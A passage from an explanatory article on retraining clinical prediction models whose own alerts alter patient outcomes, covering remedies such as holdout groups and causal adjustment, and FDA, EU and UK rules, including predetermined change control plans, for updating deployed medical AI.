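The best evidence from a model in use suggests much less damage than the simulations do. St. Michael's Hospital in Toronto has used CHARTwatch, which predicts deterioration on medical wards, since October 2020. In *Change in machine learning model performance upon retraining after deployment* (2025), Colacci, Adam and colleagues followed 100 consecutive alerts by surveying clinicians and checking patients' charts. Two of these researchers also worked on the error amplification study.

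Clinicians disagreed with 34 of the 100 alerts. For the other 66, they agreed or had already expected the patient to deteriorate. The team then simulated retraining with values based on these observations. Of the effective intervention rates they tried, 10% was closest to CHARTwatch's. They estimate that training on outcomes the model had changed would reduce the AUC by less than 2% each time, though the losses would add up over repeated retraining.

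A small effect is plausible. If the model flags 70 of every 100 patients who would deteriorate and clinicians save seven of those 70, its measured sensitivity is 63/93, or 68%, instead of 70%. This isn't entirely good news, because the effect is small only if the alerts help few patients, here 10% of those correctly flagged. A hospital that responded better to alerts would save more patients, but its records would then underestimate the model's sensitivity by more.

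The estimate is still uncertain because the retraining was simulated, the observations came from one hospital, and nobody can observe what would have happened to a treated patient without the alert. It also matters which patients clinicians save, as the antibiotics example shows. The 34 disagreements can be particularly misleading in a correction loop. If a clinician disagrees with an alert and the patient stays well, the clinician's opinion and the outcome both suggest a false alarm, but a colleague's treatment in response to the alert may have prevented the deterioration.

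### Recording what happened, and leaving patients out

The most basic remedy is to record what the model showed, who saw it, and what they did next. The University of Michigan's *What's the impact of predictive AI in the health care setting?* quotes Vaid's call for hospitals to start tracking everyone whose care a prediction has influenced. In the first example, such a log would show which of the 160 flagged patients who stayed well had received extra treatment, but not which of them needed it.

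Recording clinicians' responses has drawbacks even when software does most of it. Vaid and colleagues warn that some hospitals would have to stop using a model until they had a system to track these responses. Adam and colleagues suggest recording a clinician's opinion just before and just after she sees the prediction, which would measure the model's influence directly. They would do this only for a random sample of patients, because it interrupts work.

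Using the log to give the model another input, indicating whether clinicians intervened, can make its predictions worse. Clinicians treat the sickest patients most, so a model may learn to associate treatment with danger and predict a higher risk for patients whom treatment has protected. In the simulations by Vaid and colleagues, models relied too heavily on the extra input and did worse on new patients.

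A developer can instead leave affected patients out of the training data, but it matters which ones. Adam and colleagues got their best results by dropping everyone the model had flagged. In the first example, that would leave 800 patients, only 20 of whom deteriorated, and would remove the high-risk patients who are most important to recognise. Colacci and colleagues tried dropping only flagged patients who stayed well and found that this might help. But it would leave 40 flagged patients, all of whom deteriorated, so the next model would learn that such patients have a risk of 100% instead of 40%. The AUC might not reveal the mistake, because it depends only on how the model ranks patients.

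### Withholding the model from some patients

A hospital can collect outcomes that the model has not changed by running it in silent mode, with its output hidden from clinicians, for a random share of patients, who receive ordinary care. The developer then retrains and tests the next version on data from these patients. Flagged patients whom clinicians chose not to treat can't replace this group, because clinicians usually had a reason not to treat them.

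Suppose a hospital has 10,000 patients a year like those in the first example and withholds alerts from 10% of them. Of those 1,000 patients, 100 will deteriorate, and alerts would have saved 40 of them. In return, the hospital gets 1,000 reliable outcomes and can estimate the model's sensitivity with a standard error of about four percentage points. If alerts saved only 10% of correctly flagged patients, as in Toronto, they would have saved eight patients instead of 40. Withholding alerts therefore does the most harm when the alerts work well, which is also when the ordinary records are most misleading.

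Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues (2022) argue in *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating* that holding out a small group of patients, who are treated without the risk score, can be more ethical than using the score for everyone. Patients and practice change over time, so a score that is never updated becomes less accurate, while one retrained on outcomes it has altered becomes biased. Either way, every future patient gets a worse score. Holding out a small group limits the disadvantage to that group. Their main example is a score that helps doctors decide which pregnant women should take aspirin to prevent pre-eclampsia, a dangerous rise in blood pressure. Retraining on treated women would make the riskiest pregnancies look safer than they are. Women in the held-out group would still get the best care available without the score.

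They also prove that, under their assumptions, the total cost for N patients need only grow in proportion to N^(2/3). Eight times as many patients would mean four times the total cost, or half as much per patient. The case for holding patients out is therefore stronger for a national score than for one hospital's model.

The argument is based on total harm across the whole population, but the held-out patients are put at risk so that other people can benefit. Ansari and colleagues object that once clinicians rely on a model, withholding it may endanger patients and unfairly reduce the attention they get. One of the two patients who died in Penda Health's study had a clinician who couldn't see the model's alerts. The proof also compares holdouts only with alternatives that stay biased however much data they have, so it doesn't rule out a method that removes the bias.

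Withholding alerts is easiest to defend while nobody knows whether they help. A randomised trial at that stage can test whether they do, and also provide patient outcomes that the alerts haven't affected. Chen, Sjoding and Wiens (2025), in *Measuring Model Performance in the Presence of an Intervention*, point out that a trial's control group gives an unbiased test of the model. A trial also keeps the staff who deliver the treatment busy, whereas pausing a programme for everyone might leave them without work.

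Their method also uses data from the treated patients. It uses the control group to estimate each patient's risk without treatment. A treated patient with an estimated risk of 40% then counts as 0.4 of a patient who deteriorated and 0.6 of one who didn't. In their experiments, this led to better choices between models than using the control group alone. A hospital could apply the method to a finished trial without withholding anything from new patients, though old trial data will gradually become less relevant.

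### Estimating what would have happened

Causal adjustment uses ordinary records to estimate how patients would have fared without the alerts. One common method gives extra weight to untreated patients who resemble the treated ones. It fails if the hospital treats everyone above a fixed score, because there are then no untreated high-risk patients to weight.

Ansari and colleagues instead estimate how many bad outcomes the alerts prevented and add them back. In the first example, 6% of all patients deteriorated while the model was in use. All 200 alerts led to treatment, which lowered a patient's risk by 20 percentage points on average, so the alerts prevented deterioration in 4% of all patients. Without the alerts, 10% would have deteriorated. Subtracting the 2% who deteriorated without an alert leaves 8% whom the model correctly flagged. Its true sensitivity is therefore 80% (8/10), and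 its true precision is 40% (8/20), since it flagged 20% of all patients.

The method closely recovered the true figures in simulations, but it requires a good estimate of how well the treatment works. That is hard to get from hospital records because sicker patients get more treatment, which can make the treatment look less effective than it is. If the hospital estimated a reduction of 10 points instead of 20, it would calculate a sensitivity of 75% and a precision of 30%. No test on the records can prove that the estimate accounts for every difference between treated and untreated patients.

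The method also assumes one prediction per patient, a yes/no outcome, and a model that influences clinicians only through alerts. It corrects the model's overall performance figures but doesn't identify which 40 of the 160 patients were saved, so it doesn't supply corrected labels for retraining.

### Keeping older cases

The developer can reduce the problem by keeping outcomes from before the hospital introduced the model in the training set, since the model didn't influence them. If the old records show a 40% risk for one kind of patient and an equal number of new records show 20%, the retrained model will predict about 30%. In a test on income data, Adam and colleagues found that updating more often did more damage when each update discarded the oldest cases, but made no significant difference when they kept all the cases.

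Training only on old cases, which the model has not influenced, misses later changes in patients and practice. *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction* compared a model trained on emergency visits from 2016 and 2017 with versions retrained as new data arrived. Over the next six years, the original model averaged an AUC of 0.875, compared with 0.893 when retrained every six months and 0.892 when retrained every three months. A developer who used only data the model had not influenced would give up the gain from retraining, which is about as large as the loss that Colacci and colleagues estimate from one retraining on outcomes the model has changed.

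### Forgetting is a different problem

Retraining can also cause forgetting, even if every label is right, because learning from new cases changes parameters that the model used for old ones. For example, a model retrained only on scans from a hospital's new machine might do worse on scans from the old one.

A new version of a model can improve overall while making mistakes that the old one didn't. Suppose the old model correctly ranked 900 of 1,000 pairs of patients, each with one sick and one healthy person. The new version ranks 855 of those 900 correctly, along with 60 of the other 100. Its AUC rises from 0.90 to 0.915, but it gets 45 pairs wrong that the old model got right. The share of the old model's correct rankings that the new version keeps, here 95%, measures how compatible the new version is with the old one.

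In *Who Gets Re-ranked When a Clinical Model Gains New Data?*, Siddappa, Raju and colleagues (2026) measured a closely related loss in emergency departments. Their models used information available three hours after arrival to predict which patients a hospital would admit. One new version used the same kinds of data as the old model, and another added laboratory results, which some patients didn't have yet. Each version flagged the 20% of visits with the highest scores.

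| Admitted patients without laboratory results | Flagged after ordinary retraining | Flagged after adding laboratory data |
|---|---|---|
| First hospital | 18.8% | 4.2% |
| Second hospital | 22.6% | 4.9% |

The version with laboratory data caught more admitted patients overall, so a developer who looked only at the total would have approved it. But patients with abnormal test results moved up the list and displaced those who hadn't been tested yet. The effect on the untested patients is the same as if the model had forgotten how to recognise them. The loss came from adding a new input, though, and isn't strictly forgetting, because the developers trained both versions on the same visits. Using separate alert thresholds for patients with and without results reversed most or all of the loss and barely lowered the overall catch rate.

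To tell forgetting from the effect of altered outcomes, a developer can test the old and new versions on patients from before the model's release and on recent held-out patients, whose care the model did not influence. A new version that has forgotten will do worse than the old one on the earlier patients but may do better on the recent ones. A new version that has learned from altered outcomes will probably do worse on both. Without held-out patients, the only recent records are ones the old model has influenced, and a new version with the same bias may score well on them.

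## Rules on changing a model already in clinical use

A retrained model that passes every test may still need FDA review before release. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* explains that the FDA evaluates a device at one point in time and expects it to stay largely the same afterwards. A manufacturer that wants to change the device generally has to make another submission.

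Hospitals have even less freedom to change a model than vendors do. A hospital buys the right to run a commercial model, but the vendor keeps the parameters and the training data. If the hospital managed to retrain the model, it would be using a version that no regulator had reviewed. Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation, anyone who alters a device already on the market in a way that may affect its compliance takes on the manufacturer's legal duties. Most hospitals therefore report the error, adjust whatever settings the vendor provides, and wait for the vendor to update the model.

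The manufacturer has to decide how significant the correction is. Most AI devices in the United States reach the market through the 510(k) process, in which a company shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. According to the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), the company needs a new 510(k) for any change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, and for any major change in intended use. It can make smaller changes without a new 510(k) if it documents them in its quality system, the procedures it follows to design, test and correct its products. Retraining a model to catch more cancers will usually count as significant, because it can change the results for thousands of patients.

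### Getting permission in advance

Since December 2022, American law has let manufacturers ask for permission to change a device before they know exactly what the new version will look like. They submit a predetermined change control plan along with the device. If the FDA authorises both, the company can later make the changes in the plan without another submission. The FDA's current guidance, the August 2025 version, keeps the three parts that the 2024 text describes in detail.

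The first part describes the planned changes. The FDA wants a few specific changes that the company can test. The company must also say how often it expects to update the model, whether software or people will make the updates, and whether every hospital will get the same version.

The second part, the modification protocol, covers four subjects:

- **Data:** how the company will collect new cases, establish the right answers and keep test cases away from the developers.
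- **Retraining:** which parts of the model may change, and what will trigger retraining, such as a certain number of new cases or signs of drift.
- **Testing:** the measures, the statistical methods and the pass marks.
- **Release:** how the company will install the update, tell users about it and monitor the results.

The FDA also asks whether errors in the reference standard are likely to coincide with the model's errors. They often will if the reference outlines began as the model's drafts.

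The company has to compare each new version with both the original device and the most recent version. If a test compared each update only with the previous version and allowed it to lose up to two percentage points of specificity, five updates could lose ten points in total without any of them failing. A comparison with the original would reveal the loss.

The third part, the impact assessment, sets out the benefits and risks of each change, including the risk of bias, and how the company will reduce those risks. It also describes how the changes affect one another and what their combined effect would be.

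If a new version misses a pass mark, the company must record the failure and hold the update back. It can repeat the test only if it traces the failure to something unrelated to the plan. A company that departs from its plan and releases the update anyway risks seizure of the product or a court injunction.

### Retraining a chest X-ray model on its misses

Suppose the manufacturer of the model that missed the nodule behind the heart has such a plan. It may retrain the model on biopsy-confirmed cancers that the model missed, mixed with ordinary cases. To pass, the new version must have significantly higher sensitivity, and the 95% confidence interval for the change in specificity must rule out a fall of more than three percentage points.

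The test set contains X-rays from 400 patients with cancer and 1,000 without. They come from hospitals that supplied no training cases, since the FDA says test data should generally come from different sites. Both versions read every X-ray:

| | Only the new version is right | Only the old version is right | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 patients with cancer | 36 | 12 | Sensitivity up 6 points |
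| 1,000 patients without cancer | 40 | 50 | Specificity down 1 point |

If only the new version is right in b cases and only the old one in c, out of n, the standard error of the change is:

SE = √[b + c − (b − c)²/n] / n

For specificity, this gives 0.95 points, so the confidence interval runs from a fall of 2.9 points to a rise of 0.9. The interval for sensitivity runs from a gain of 2.7 points to a gain of 9.3. The new version passes both tests.

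With only 200 healthy patients and the same rates of disagreement, the specificity interval would include a drop of 5.2 points. The new version would fail, although the measured drop would still be one point. Testing on too few healthy patients can therefore block an acceptable update.

The FDA's guidance includes hypothetical products, one of which checks chest X-rays for misplaced feeding tubes. Applying the same reasoning to the cancer model gives these answers:

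| Proposed change | Result |
|---|---|
| Retrain on biopsy-confirmed misses and pass both tests | Inside the plan |
| Accept images from more X-ray machines | Inside, if the plan includes this change and its tests |
| Retrain on radiologists' "disagree" clicks instead of biopsy results | New submission, because the protocol requires biopsies |
| Detect pneumothorax as well | New submission |
| Use an adult model on children | New submission |
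| Send results directly to patients | New submission |
| Correct a spelling mistake on the screen | Neither, but the company documents it |

The rule about "disagree" clicks follows an example in which a company retrains ventilator software as planned but has to use a different reference standard. The FDA would require a new submission even though the plan included the retraining. A manufacturer that expects to learn from clinicians' corrections should therefore decide early how it will check those corrections.

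An unexpected improvement can fall outside a plan. In another of the FDA's examples, a company retrains a patient monitor that detects when someone becomes unstable, and finds that the new version can also predict instability. The company needs a new submission before it can advertise that ability.

### How many devices have a plan

Very few manufacturers use this route. *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports on a study by Dabek and colleagues of 794 AI devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025. Only 43 (5.4%) had a plan. In the FDA databases the researchers used, 90% of those 43 had a list of changes, 83% a protocol and 72% an impact assessment, but some of the missing parts may exist in confidential documents.

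Eglovitch doesn't say how many of the plans cover retraining. The FDA considers three broad types of change suitable: better performance from retraining, new sources or types of input, and limited changes in use, such as tuning a model for a subgroup of its existing patients. Fibresolve, which helps diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a lung-scarring disease, was retrained under such a plan. According to *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*, the updated version had to meet the same sensitivity and specificity targets as the original. The developers also kept each patient's data in only one of the training, tuning and test sets, and checked that the model's performance didn't fall unacceptably for any subgroup.

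Dabek and colleagues call the low uptake a possible missed opportunity and say the barriers are still unidentified. One barrier may be that a company has to predict its model's faults. A general plan to retrain on new cases would cover nodules behind the heart, but if the best remedy were to add a side-view X-ray as an input, the company would need to have anticipated that. Changing the plan also usually requires a new submission.

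### The European Union and the United Kingdom

In the EU, independent organisations called notified bodies certify most medical AI. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* explains that medical device law controls changes mainly through these bodies and the manufacturer's quality system. Before retraining a certified model, a company will normally have to discuss the change with its notified body.

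The AI Act adds a second test, under which a "substantial modification" to a high-risk system requires a new conformity assessment, the procedure for showing that a product meets the law. The Act exempts changes that the provider defined at the first assessment and included in the technical documentation, an exception that resembles the American plan. But it doesn't specify how much detail the provider must give, and "substantial modification" has no direct equivalent in device law. A change could therefore count as settled in advance under one law but not the other.

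These parts of the Act don't apply to medical devices yet. An amendment postponed them, and National Law Review reports that it came into force on 27 July 2026. CMS, a law firm, gives the new date for AI in medical devices as 2 August 2028. Device law may also change, because the European Commission proposed a revision in December 2025. RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions* describes amendments that keep most of the proposal.

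The United Kingdom has taken a similar approach in principle. In 2023 its medicines and devices regulator, the MHRA, joined the FDA and Health Canada in publishing guiding principles for these plans, which call for clearly defined changes that a manufacturer can verify. The principles are advice, so British updates still need any review that device law requires. Many devices in British hospitals also have European certification, so a delay at an EU notified body can hold up corrections in the UK.

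### Models that hospitals build themselves

EU device law exempts hospitals from many of the usual requirements for devices they make and use themselves. To qualify, a hospital must have a suitable quality system, explain why no equivalent product on the market meets its patients' needs, and review its experience with the device. It can't make the device on an industrial scale or transfer it to another organisation. A hospital that qualifies can correct its model without waiting for a vendor or a notified body, but it must do the testing that they would otherwise do or check.

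US law has no matching exemption for hospitals, though in practice the FDA has concentrated on products that companies sell. The FDA would probably treat a hospital that supplies its model to others as a manufacturer.

### Language models and prompts

In the United States, whether software is regulated as a medical device depends on what the finished product is for, so a general language model isn't one merely because a doctor can ask it a medical question. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) explains that the FDA considers, among other things, whether software supports a professional's judgement or replaces it, and whether the professional can independently check the reasons for its advice.

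If the product is a medical device, changing its prompt can matter as much as retraining the model. Penda Health changed which patient visits set off red alerts by rewriting instructions and examples in the prompt. The FDA's August 2026 paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, discusses how to handle changes to prompts, to the sources a model searches and to the model itself. The options range from a note in the manufacturer's records to FDA authorisation before release, with a predetermined plan as one possibility. The paper is for discussion only, so none of these options is policy yet. Comments closed on 19 October.

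The hardest case is a change that the device's manufacturer didn't make. If a product sends questions to another company's model, that company may update the model without the manufacturer's knowledge. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) recommends agreeing in advance on a fixed version and notice of changes. Innolitics, which sells regulatory services to manufacturers, has also proposed rerunning a performance test every night. Suppose a company reruns 500 cases and normally sees about 10 changed answers, because a language model can answer the same question differently each time. A night with 30 changed answers would strongly suggest that something was different. Clinicians would still have to read those answers to tell whether the model had improved.

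The FDA is also considering a voluntary, confidential file in which the developer of a general model could describe the model's training data and known weaknesses and commit to announcing updates. Makers of medical products could refer to the file in their submissions. A developer may see little reason to take part if medicine is a small market for it.

Product design can limit the effect of an update. Innolitics describes UpDoc, which the FDA cleared in December 2025, as a conversational interface around a fixed protocol. Replacing the language model wouldn't change such a protocol, though the new model could still misinterpret a patient's answer.

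### Locked releases or continuous learning

The FDA's guidance allows for update schedules ranging from once a year or less often to continuous learning, in which software changes the model as new data arrive. The agency will consider plans for automatic updates and suggests limiting what those updates can change.

The argument for continuous learning is that delay harms patients. *Regulating digital surgery to balance safety and innovation*, a white paper from the surgeons' society SAGES, warns that without well-designed plans, regulatory bottlenecks could hold back improvements. Suppose a model reads the X-rays of 10,000 people with lung cancer each year, and an update would raise its sensitivity from 90% to 92%. If the update were delayed by six months, the model would miss 100 more cancers, although radiologists would find some of them anyway.

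Nobody knows whether an update is better until it has been tested, and an automatic update that makes the model worse still reaches patients. Measuring a sensitivity of about 90% with a standard error of one percentage point requires 900 confirmed cancers. A single national version would accumulate these in about five weeks, plus the time needed for biopsies. If each hospital's copy learned separately, a hospital with 100 cancers a year would need nine years, and by then the model would have changed many times.

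Locked releases make such tests possible. They also give investigators a fixed version to examine after an error and leave time to remove mistaken corrections before the model learns from them. The main objection is that a locked model can become outdated while its manufacturer prepares the next version. A hospital can sometimes compensate by changing a threshold or routing rule, as with the mammography and artery models, but it can't teach a locked model to recognise a new disease.

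Periodic releases seem better for most diagnostic models. Establishing the right answer is usually the slow part of a correction loop, and retraining more often doesn't make biopsy results arrive sooner. In the study of emergency admissions, retraining every three months was no better than retraining every six. A manufacturer can also keep training candidate versions and running them in silent mode, then release one only when it passes.

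The FDA's discussion paper also raises the possibility of accepting more uncertainty before generative AI is released in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Innolitics favours this because a study before release covers only one version of the model and one group of patients. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, notes that the FDA has made similar suggestions before but in her experience has been reluctant to follow them. The FDA's reluctance is reasonable unless the monitoring includes random audits, because many errors go unreported.

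### Who controls the corrections

A single correction may combine a patient's scan, a vendor's output and a radiologist's opinion. The hospital usually holds the scan and the biopsy result, but only the vendor can use them to retrain the model. Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input on Real-World Performance of AI-Enabled Medical Devices* lists patient consent, privacy law and licensing among the issues that arise when hospitals supply data for AI devices.

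A contract should state whether the vendor may train on the corrections, whether it may use them for other products, and what happens to them when the contract ends. The hospital should also keep its own copy of the corrections in a standard format. Otherwise it could lose years of corrected outlines when it changes supplier, or be unable to test a rival's model on them.

A patient who agrees to a scan hasn't necessarily agreed to help develop a commercial product. In the United States, a hospital can share records without the patient's authorisation if it removes identifying details to the standard set by HIPAA, the health privacy law. European law is stricter about data that someone could link back to a patient, even if codes have replaced the names. Proposed amendments to the EU's data protection law were still under negotiation when White & Case published *EU AI Omnibus enters into force,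 amending the AI Act*.

Corrections are harder to anonymise than ordinary training cases because they tend to involve unusual patients, and a free-text comment may mention a rare condition, a date or a colleague's name. Asking every patient for consent gives them more control, but if older or sicker patients agree less often, the next version of the model will be trained on fewer of their cases.

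Withdrawing consent is also difficult, because deleting a patient's X-ray from the training set doesn't remove its influence from a model already trained on it. The manufacturer could leave the image out of the next version, but it also has to keep records of how it built and tested the current one. Hospitals should explain this before patients agree.

### Finding out that the model has changed

Under the FDA's guidance, manufacturers should state in a device's labelling, which includes its instructions, that the device has an authorised plan. After an update, they should describe what changed, the data behind the change and the new version's performance. According to Eglovitch, 70% of the devices whose plans covered notification used changes to the labelling or instructions, 33% used messages within the software, 30% used direct correspondence and 18% used release notes. More than half used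 at least two methods.

A radiologist who has learned to discount a model's false alarms from nipple shadows needs to know when a new version has fixed them, or she may dismiss a real nodule. A revised instruction manual is easy to miss, so hospitals should ask for direct notice before installation, as well as a version number on every result and a way to return to the old version.

The radiologists can also check for themselves what the update would change by running both versions on recent X-rays and reading only those where the answers differ. At the rates in the invented test, and with cancer in 1% of patients, the answers would differ on about 90 of every 1,000 X-rays.

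The FDA also asks manufacturers whether they will rerun earlier patients' data on a new version and report any differences that matter clinically. For a hospital that took 50,000 chest X-rays last year, the new version would flag about 2,500 that the old one had cleared. About 45 of those would be from patients with cancer, some not yet diagnosed. Someone would have to compare all 2,500 with the original reports and later scans to find the undiagnosed patients.
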